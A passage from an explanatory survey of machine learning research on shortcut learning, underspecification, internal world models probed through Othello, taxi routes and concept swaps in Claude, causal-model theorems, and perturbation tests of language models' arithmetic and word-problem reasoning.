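In the most surprising version of the experiment, the simple linear feature was only 95 per cent accurate and the complex banded features were 100 per cent accurate. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95 per cent on new data. They scored between 98 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the other 5 per cent of training examples one at a time, without learning the pattern that explained them all. The bird classifier may have done something similar with its 56 waterbirds on land.

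For a small network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues prove that training puts nearly all the weight on the linear feature and leaves a three-band feature close to its starting value. The first few steps of training suggest why. Larger values of the linear feature always favour the same class, so the average loss has a clear slope and the weight on that feature grows quickly. The three-band feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides, so a larger weight helps about as many examples as it hurts, and the loss has almost no slope at first. By the time the network could use the bands, the linear feature has already brought the loss close to zero, leaving little slope to change the weights further.

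These results all come from data that the researchers built. They hypothesize that the shortcuts in real data are also usually the simple features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier work had used such semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". They supply one and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Whether a feature is simple also depends on the network. Location was an easy cue for the star-and-moon network but would have been useless to a convolutional one.

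### Shortcuts when the core feature is enough

Simplicity bias explains reliance on a shortcut only when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines tasks where the shortcut lacks this advantage. In these tasks, the core feature predicts the answer perfectly with a straight boundary, and the shortcut has just two values and is sometimes wrong. Training still produced classifiers that relied on the shortcut, which Nagarajan and colleagues attribute to two causes they call statistical and geometric skew.

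Statistical skew comes from the order in which training learns. Let the right answer be $y = \pm 1$, let the core feature equal $y$ every time, and let the shortcut equal $y$ with probability $p$. At the start, the loss is about the same on every example, so the first step moves the two weights in proportion to each feature's average agreement with the answer:

$$(w_{\text{core}},\, w_{\text{shortcut}}) \;\propto\; (1,\; 2p-1)$$

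With $p = 0.95$, the shortcut gets 0.9 times as much weight as the core feature. Later steps reduce its share, because the examples where the shortcut is wrong have the largest losses, but the steps shrink as the answers improve. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's decays only like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million. In practice training stops long before that, so the model can still get an input wrong when the core feature is faint and the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

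They tested this on networks by making a balanced set of pictures, then copying the ones in which the shortcut was right until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. The copies added no new information about digits or objects, but networks trained with them relied more on the shortcut.

Geometric skew would remain even if training never stopped. Under certain conditions, a linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the one with the smallest weights that still puts every example on the right side of the boundary by a fixed margin. On real images, the weights needed to do this with core features alone grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger collection contains more hard cases. A bird classifier would therefore need large weights to fit every picture using only the bird. It could instead put a modest weight on the background, which fits most pictures, and use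 the bird to fit the exceptions. Because there are few exceptions, this takes smaller weights overall.

Write $r$ for the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit everything, in both cases with core features alone. For a shortcut with values $\pm 1$, its weight then lies within these bounds:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{shortcut}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

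As the shortcut gets closer to perfect, exceptions become rarer, $r$ shrinks and the lower bound on the weight approaches 1. When $r$ is below one-sixteenth, the weight is above one half, so reversing the shortcut moves the examples nearest the boundary to the wrong side. If the shortcut is no better than chance, the exceptions are half the data, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper bound drops to about zero.

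The proofs cover linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues think real problems add further causes, and one of their experiments shows how hard these are to anticipate. In a collection of cat and dog pictures, they tinted most blue and a few green, with no link between tint and animal. A network's accuracy fell by 20 per cent or more when every test picture was green. Auditing the dataset only for cues correlated with the label would probably have missed this problem.

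### The same training, different shortcuts

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way often have different faults, even though the pressures described so far, from the data and the learning procedure, would push them all towards the same shortcut. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out score.

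D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this rate. If it is 0.2 per day, a transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits exactly, and so does a rate of 0.6 with two and a half. With these invented numbers, about 30 per cent of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. Fitting the early data better cannot show which forecast is right. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ at which the fitting began.

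Neural networks also start from arbitrary values set by a random seed. The team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger image collection, was more accurate on every test, but its standard deviation still rose from 0.09 points on ordinary pictures to 1.9 on pictures with altered contrast. The effect was smaller for photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, where the spread was only two to five times that on ordinary pictures.

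D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, by running the initial training five times and then running further training 20 times on each result. One task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The sentence always contains enough information to decide, but a model can also take a shortcut and guess from whether the job mentioned is more common among men or women. All the versions scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the standard test, but the correlation between their gender associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

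This is relevant to Miller and colleagues' tumour classifiers, because models with the same score at the old hospitals varied widely in accuracy at a new one. It also matters for maintenance. Retraining a system with a new seed may change which shortcuts it uses, even if the held-out score stays the same.

### What counts as an error

Calling texture or scenery a shortcut assumes a view of what the system should have learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), using adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarises their argument that each image contains robust features, which people can perceive and an attack leaves intact, and non-robust features, which people cannot perceive and an attack can change. Both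 kinds help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues supported this by training classifiers on data with only non-robust features, and the classifiers performed well.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) adds that these features predict the labels of new, natural pictures, even though people cannot recognise them. On this view, a network that uses them has not malfunctioned, because its designers asked for correct labels and got a rule that produces them. The rule looks wrong only because the designers had a different one in mind. Geirhos and colleagues make much the same point about their stars and moons example, where the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

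Later work has weakened the claim that non-robust features are useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions whether a feature is truly useful if it helps only with the kind of training Ilyas and colleagues used. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) reports findings that non-robust features do well when a network learns from labelled examples, but poorly when it learns without labels or must transfer what it learned to another task. This suggests that, unlike shape, they are tied to one task.

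The point about intentions survives, and Nagarajan and colleagues have a definition that makes it usable. They take a list $\mathbb{D}$ of all the conditions that matter and look for the classifier whose error under the worst of them is lowest:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\; \max_{\mathcal{D}\in\mathbb{D}}\; L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$$

The core features are those that $h^*$ uses, and every other feature is a potential shortcut. Changing the list can change which features are core. For example, snow is a good sign of a bear for a camera that will only watch places where the two occur together. Whether a classifier has made an error of this kind is therefore a factual question only once someone has written the list, which the training loss does not include.

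### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks trained on one labelled dataset. Current systems learn first from vast amounts of text and images. Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that more data would dilute individual shortcuts, because many shortcuts reflect how the world is arranged. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a bigger collection of photographs will contain more cows on grass.

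Recent results on vision-language models support them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models with questions about real pictures containing a misleading correlation, and found that even the best model frequently relied on it. Further training on synthetic examples improved the models' answers, even on misleading patterns that were new to them, so this reliance can be partly corrected. But the training also lowered their overall performance. The two-feature example predicts such a drop, since a shortcut that is usually right helps on ordinary questions. But further training can damage a model in other ways, so the drop alone does not prove that shortcuts had been raising the scores.

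In systems that describe images, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) links shortcuts to hallucination, in which a model's description includes an object that is not in the picture. If an object often appears in a particular scene in the training data, the scene alone can be enough for the model to include the object. The labels for the beach photographs had the opposite error, omitting a visible cow, but both errors could come from relying on context.

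Such shortcuts are harder to find than the one in the bird pictures, which Sagawa and colleagues knew about because they had put it there. According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), most methods for discovering unknown shortcuts look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a defined classification task. A general-purpose model often has no such task and no clear score, so there may be no low-scoring group to find.

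## What a deeper representation would be, and how to look for one

Researchers can look for shortcuts that don't show up in test scores by examining the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. But first they have to decide what would count as better than a shortcut.

A conceptual representation is an internal encoding of the things and relations that produce the data, and it can be reused in new situations. Saying that a program has a concept of a bear makes three claims. First, some pattern in its internal activity tracks the bear and not the snow around it. Second, this pattern combines with others, so the program can handle a bear behind a fence without a separate encoding for fenced bears. Third, the pattern affects the output, even for pictures unlike the training examples. Each claim can be partly true, and one can hold without the others. Where a situation changes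 over time, researchers look for a world model, an internal model of how a domain's states change that a system can use to predict or plan.

Correct answers do not establish any of this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move unless that column is full. With 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

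### Reading the board: probes

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a world model in a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network, a small language model with eight layers, learned to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3", without being given the board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a second network was trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

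To find out whether the network encoded the board, the team used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's internal activity. Here, the variable was whether a square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, while probes with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7 per cent when applied to the network's seventh layer.

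A probe is itself a trained program, so it might be computing the board from the moves instead of reading it from the network. Li and colleagues checked this by training the same probes on a network with random weights, and those probes had an error of about 26 per cent. The trained network must therefore do most of the computation that turns the moves into a board.

The result also depends on which variable the researcher chooses. Earlier linear probes of the network failed because they tested for black and white. A follow-up study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reports a linear encoding of the board in the same network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the follow-up got different results when it recorded squares according to whose turn it was instead of by colour.

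Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. The network might never use it.

### Changing the board: interventions

A researcher can test whether a network uses an encoding by changing it and checking whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed one square changed, for example the disc on E6 from white to black. They had to repeat the adjustment in every later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board from activity the team had not changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

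Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (missing or illegal moves), compared with 2.68 without the team's change to the network. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially strong evidence for a usable board model, because none of those positions could have occurred in training.

An intervention of this kind shows that an encoding affects the output in the cases tested, but not that the network tracks the board correctly in all cases. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this by checking whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games did well. Another Othello network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, allowed different continuations for most such pairs and failed immediately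 when the researchers forced it into unusual moves, although the two networks had scored similarly on older tests.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model. It shows that the first result was not peculiar to one network, but being able to read the board from a network's internal features is the same kind of evidence that failed to separate the random-game network from the championship one.

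### Swapping concepts in a large language model

Othello has an exact board that researchers can look for, but ordinary language does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used words as the variables instead. It studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Each layer of such a model updates a long list of numbers, $h_\ell$. The team measured how a small change in that list at one position in a text affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

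$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from the activity's role in a particular sentence.

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the middle layers. When the team replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping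 the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "spider" direction contained some "8".

The researchers also tested whether a concept combines with others. When they exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, all three answers changed correctly. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. So some encodings are reusable, as the definition requires, but this method did not find one for every concept.

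The most informative result for brittleness came from passages in Spanish. When researchers swapped the model's encoding of "Spanish" for that of "French", the model named French as the language of the passage. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the encoding it used to answer questions about the language did not control its writing. A model can therefore have a concept and use it in one task while something else, possibly a shortcut, determines its output in another.

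The method mainly covers concepts that are a single unit in the model's vocabulary, and the directions it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Anthropic studied its own models, although *J-Space*, a walk-through on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The questions were about familiar facts, so unlike the impossible Othello boards, they did not test the concepts on unfamiliar inputs.

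### Taking an algorithm apart: circuits

Circuit analysis goes further than probes and interventions because it aims to explain the whole calculation, from input to output, and identify which parts of the network carry out each step. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for small networks trained on modular addition. In modular addition, the answer to $a + b$ is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$, like adding hours on a clock.

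The networks had learned to add by rotation. They turn each number into an angle on a circle, $\omega a$ with $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and combine the two angles with a school identity:

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. The angles wrap around the circle, so taking the remainder requires no separate step.

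With a single value of $k$, some wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one. If $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. With $k = 40$, the next number scores about $-0.61$, so adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for its neighbour. Other wrong answers still score close to 2, and adding more values of $k$ helps rule them out. The networks used between three and eight values, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

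Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by removing parts of the calculation and observing the effect. They also tracked the calculation through training. These networks first memorise their examples, and their accuracy on new sums rises suddenly much later. The rotation mechanism, however, grew gradually, and the memorised answers faded afterwards.

Of the three methods, finding a complete circuit gives the strongest evidence, because it lets us predict what the network will do on untested inputs. But researchers have found complete circuits mostly in tiny networks on exact tasks, and a result may not carry over even to a similar network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports earlier findings that networks trained with different settings learn different mechanisms for the same task, modular addition.

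Failing to find structure in a network is also weak evidence that there is none. Networks that multiply with remainders seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers took this as a sign of a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had analysed the networks with mathematics suited to addition. When $p$ is prime, every number from 1 to $p-1$ is a power of some fixed number $g$ (after taking remainders on division by $p$), so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, with $p = 7$ and $g = 3$, $2 = 3^2$ and $4 = 3^4$, so $2 \times 4$ is $3^6$, which is 1. Analysis in terms of these exponents showed that the networks use a few clear frequencies and the same sort of clock.

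### Arithmetic by many small rules

Large language models, which learn arithmetic from text, seem to do it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues labelled individual neurons by the rule each carries out, and concluded that these models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They classified one neuron, which raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", partly as a detector of results between 4 and 6.

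No single rule like this can add two numbers, but several together can narrow down the answer. If one rule favours results from 330 to 339 and another favours results that end in 4, only 334 satisfies both. A collection of such rules can be accurate where they overlap enough and wrong elsewhere. Nothing in the collection corresponds to addition itself.

A model can be structured at one level and a patchwork at another. Gurnee and colleagues report that when Opus 4.5 was given $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order in successive layers. The model was carrying out the steps in sequence, but this does not show whether it computed each step with an algorithm or with overlapping rules.

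### Streets that cannot exist

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to simulate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and probes could usually read the taxi's location from their activity.

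The researchers then applied the same test as in Othello. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, and counted how often it still completed a valid route. All figures in the table are percentages, and a network with the true map would score 100 in the last four columns.

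| Training routes | Location read by probe | Same place treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

A navigation tool built on the first network would pass an ordinary test but fail once a few roads were closed. The probe scores were of little use in predicting that failure.

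The team also drew the street map implied by each network's directions. The maps contained streets that ran at impossible angles or needed flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the random-walk network made them, the map was much closer to the real one.

However, the random-walk network still completed 97 per cent of routes when half its turns were detours, even though its map was impossible too. An incoherent world model is therefore not always brittle. An engineer needs to know whether the map's errors lie where the system will have to go.

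### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained on orbits learns Kepler's description or Newton's explanation. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point, reasoning that a network with a Newtonian model should need only a few to predict the remaining forces correctly.

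The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different law for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for particular tasks.

This test avoids a weakness of probes, which cannot tell which of several readable encodings a network uses. But it measures which patterns the network extends most readily from a few examples, so the force could still be encoded somewhere that this training did not reach. The failure also has a simpler explanation. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's description was enough to predict it. The training task did not require the rule the researchers had in mind, as with the stars and moons that a network could sort by location. *From Kepler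 to Newton* (2026) reports that forces failed to appear even with 20 billion units of training data, and points to the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it learns most easily, as a guide to which model it acquires.

A network could give the right output on every available test and still have poor internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured when it splits up information that should be stored together, and entangled when behaviours that should be independent affect each other. Suppose a program that draws faces stores the left and right eyes separately. Its faces may look perfect, but a change to the eye colour might alter only one eye, or change the mouth as well. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence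 II* (2025) makes a related causal argument that two representations can match on all observed data and still disagree once somebody intervenes. That fractured entangled representations are common, particularly in large models, is still a hypothesis.

### What robustness requires

These studies describe particular networks, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any system that performs well under enough kinds of shift must have learned a causal model. An "agent" in the paper is anything that makes a decision from observations and receives a score $U$, so an image classifier counts. A causal model is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities. It predicts what happens when somebody changes a variable.

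The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which set or transform one variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of these. For each shift $\sigma$, the agent's average score must come within $\delta$ of the best possible:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's rule for choosing and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best rule. If this holds for every such shift, then in almost all decision problems of this kind an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. For small $\delta$ the error grows in proportion to $\delta$, and at $\delta = 0$ the model is exact.

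An invented example shows how decisions can reveal causes. An agent must guess whether a machine will overheat, and scores a point if it is right. An experimenter tells it that the fan is off and that, with probability $q$, somebody will overheat the machine directly. If $\theta$ is the chance of overheating with the fan off and no interference, the total chance is $q + (1-q)\theta$. A perfect agent changes its guess to "overheat" when the total chance passes one half. If the change comes at $q = 0.2$, $\theta$ must be 0.375. If it comes at $q = 0.4$ when the fan is on, the corresponding chance is about 0.17. The experimenter has learned the fan's causal effect from yes-or-no guesses alone. The proof extends this method to whole networks of causes.

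The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must do well under every local intervention on every relevant variable, although it may know which shift has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the decision must not change the environment in ways that affect the score. This last condition holds for diagnosis from a scan but not for driving. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without it, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work whose title claims that it does. Some shifts don't fit the framework naturally, such as biased selection of cases or the appearance of new variables, so the theorem is little help with a disease that nobody had described when the system was built.

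The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. The training data may not contain enough information, since the same correlation between two variables can arise whichever one causes the other. Nor does the theorem show that a causal model can be found inside the system. Richens and Everitt call the agent's rule "informationally equivalent" to one, but so is an enormous table listing the right decision for every shift. A system that copes with only a few shifts may have learned only part of the causal model.

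For safety, the theorem is most useful in its contrapositive form. If a system's decisions do not contain an approximately correct causal model, there must be some local intervention under which the system falls short by more than $\delta$. The theorem does not show which intervention this is or how likely it is to occur.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result for agents that act on their environment and pursue goals made up of several steps. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and $\hat P$ the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. If the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent, then

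$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 11 percentage points for an event with a probability of one half, and 2.1 points for an event with a probability of 1 per cent. The second bound is more than twice the probability itself, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible, even though a one-in-a-hundred event is common enough to matter in road traffic or medicine.

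Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, so a system that handles many different requests may still fail when conditions change.

### Whether prediction at scale is enough

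Researchers disagree about whether training a network to predict ever more data will give it good world models. Kumar and colleagues call the view that it will "representational optimism", and say it rests on the usually unstated belief that representations improve with scale. The opposing view, as Li and colleagues describe it, is that sequence prediction is inherently limited and that good performance may come from memorising a long list of correlations. They trace this view partly to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

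Another position is that a system needs no world model. Richens and colleagues attribute it to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge from acting and perceiving, with the world serving as its own best model. Their theorem contradicts this position for agents that reliably pursue long goals. They see the theorem as a reason to build world models into systems explicitly, and cite a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun as one design that does so. But the theorem is equally compatible with optimism about scale, because a network could learn the necessary model through prediction alone.

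The Othello and taxi results are more direct evidence on this. In both cases the network trained on random behaviour had the better model, but it was also trained on far more data, so either variety or quantity could be responsible. The taxi study partly separates the two. The network trained on traffic-adjusted routes was about seventeen times larger than the one trained on plain shortest routes, and was trained on about ten times as many journeys, yet it handled detours no better. Both were trained almost entirely on sensible journeys, in which a driver rarely has to recover from a wrong turn.

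## Language models on altered and novel problems

Vafa, Chen and colleagues built the training data for their taxi networks, so they knew which kinds of journey it lacked. Nobody outside a few companies knows this about a large language model, because the training text includes much of the public internet and developers rarely publish a full list. A question that looks new to a researcher may already be answered on a forum, and copies of a popular test have probably spread to many websites. If test questions get into the training data, a problem researchers call contamination, a high score may measure only recall.

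Even a complete list of the training text would not show whether a problem is out-of-distribution. The sum 4,817 + 2,956 may appear nowhere in the text, while thousands of similar sums do. The answer depends on how similar two examples must be for one to count as practice for the other, and there is no agreed measure of that.

A perturbation test avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a problem. The tester changes the surface and keeps the structure, or the reverse, and checks whether the answers change with the surface or with the structure. The tester doesn't need to know whether the original was in the training data, only that the altered version is less likely to be there. The example below is shortened from one in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024).

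| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are rather small. How many kiwis does he have? |

The answer to both versions is 190. The language models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B answered 185 to the altered version because they subtracted the five small kiwis.

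### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept each task the same but changed its conditions. They write a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$ into an output under conditions $w$. In ordinary arithmetic, $f$ is addition and $w$ includes the use of base 10. Most tests vary only $x$, but Wu and colleagues varied $w$ in 11 tasks, including programming, logic, chess and drawing, and called the altered versions counterfactual tasks.

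In base nine, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. So 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. Anyone who understands column addition can do this by carrying at nine instead of ten.

A model could fail only because it misunderstood the instruction, so the team added an easier check on the same rule. For arithmetic, the model had to give the next whole number. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on 1,000 two-digit sums per base when it was asked to reason step by step.

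| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number (the check) | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did arithmetic more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. This suggests that its accuracy depended on how often a base appears in text.

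Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in three of the bases even with 16 examples. But the examples closed the gap in base 8 and raised accuracy in base 9 by 50 points. Much of the original gap therefore came from the model failing to apply a procedure that it could follow when given examples.

Models also did much worse when other tasks were altered. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5 per cent of short Python programs, but only 24.8 per cent when the instructions said that lists were numbered from one instead of zero. When asked to draw a house upside down, it sometimes wrote code that drew the house the right way up. In logic problems, all the models made more mistakes when the premises were false in the real world, although the truth of the premises does not affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

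The comparison assumes that both versions are equally hard. Wu and colleagues admit they could not always ensure this, since sums in base nine, for instance, have slightly more digits on average. They also expect people would cope with the new rules given enough time, but they did not test this. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the counterfactual ones too, much as Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers. For this reason, Wu and colleagues think a model can do some reasoning and some reciting.

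### School problems with an extra clause

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best models solved about 95 per cent of its test questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of those questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that affect the answer, and another version by adding a clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models tested.

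| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two more necessary clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the stronger models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues called the drop statistically significant for most models, but they treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, when a score of 90 per cent on 100 problems has a sampling error of about three points. Critics argued for a test that allows for this error, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is not significant under the critics' assumptions. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models had memorised GSM8K.

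The drops in the last column are much too large for this objection to hold. The o1-preview model handled two more necessary clauses, such as a second price cut during a phone call and a discount on large bills, but lost 15 points when the problem had one unnecessary clause, so longer problems with more steps did not cause its errors.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. If so, a model could solve nearly all of them with the shortcut of turning every statement into an operation. One problem gives present-day prices and includes the irrelevant fact that they were 10 per cent lower last year. The o1-preview model subtracted 10 per cent.

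Some of the altered problems are less clear. One is about how much more some loaves cost than some muffins, "if we plan to donate" a few of each. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader might reasonably leave out the donated items. The paper gives no scores for people, so we can't tell how many of the errors are unique to machines.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the test with irrelevant clauses written by Claude Opus 4.7 and added filler clauses as a control. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. Filler containing a number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when models wrote out their reasoning and by 6.7 points when they answered directly. Clauses designed to look relevant lowered it by roughly ten points in both cases. At least half of the effect therefore comes from having a spare number in the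 problem, and the rest from the clause's apparent relevance. The weakness was still present in 2026. The ten-point loss is about a third of GPT-4o's loss in 2024, but the clauses are different, so comparing the two figures does not measure progress.

### Facts learned in one direction

Researchers can also make sure that test material is new by inventing it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up facts about people who don't exist and trained existing models further on these facts. One was that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The training data had 30 rewordings of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order.

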